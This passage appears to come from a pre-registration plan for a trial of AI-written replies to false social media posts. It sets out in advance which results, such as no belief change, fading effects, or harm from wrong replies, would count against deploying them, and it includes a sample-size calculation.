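Before the trial, researchers should write down which results would count against AI replies. To count against them, a result's confidence interval has to exclude any benefit large enough to matter. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small trial can miss a real benefit.

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| The interval for people who see a pinned reply excludes a fall in false belief of 0.08 points | Expecting replies to change beliefs even when people see them |
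| Belief in false posts falls but sensitivity does not rise | Pinning replies, since readers have only become warier |
| Wrong replies cost true posts more belief in total than right ones take from false posts | Any public replies until the AI makes fewer errors |
| The effect is gone after a month, or inferences never change | Treating a reply as a lasting correction |
| Habitually misleading accounts post more misleading material after a request | Replying to those accounts where few readers will see it |
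| People propose fewer notes under posts with a reply | Replying to posts that would otherwise get a note |

The trial could meet the standard in the first row. With 1,100 people and no real effect, the interval would run from about −0.06 to +0.06, which excludes a fall of 0.08. If pinned replies passed every test but ordinary replies reached almost nobody, the case against deployment would apply to where the replies now appear in the thread.
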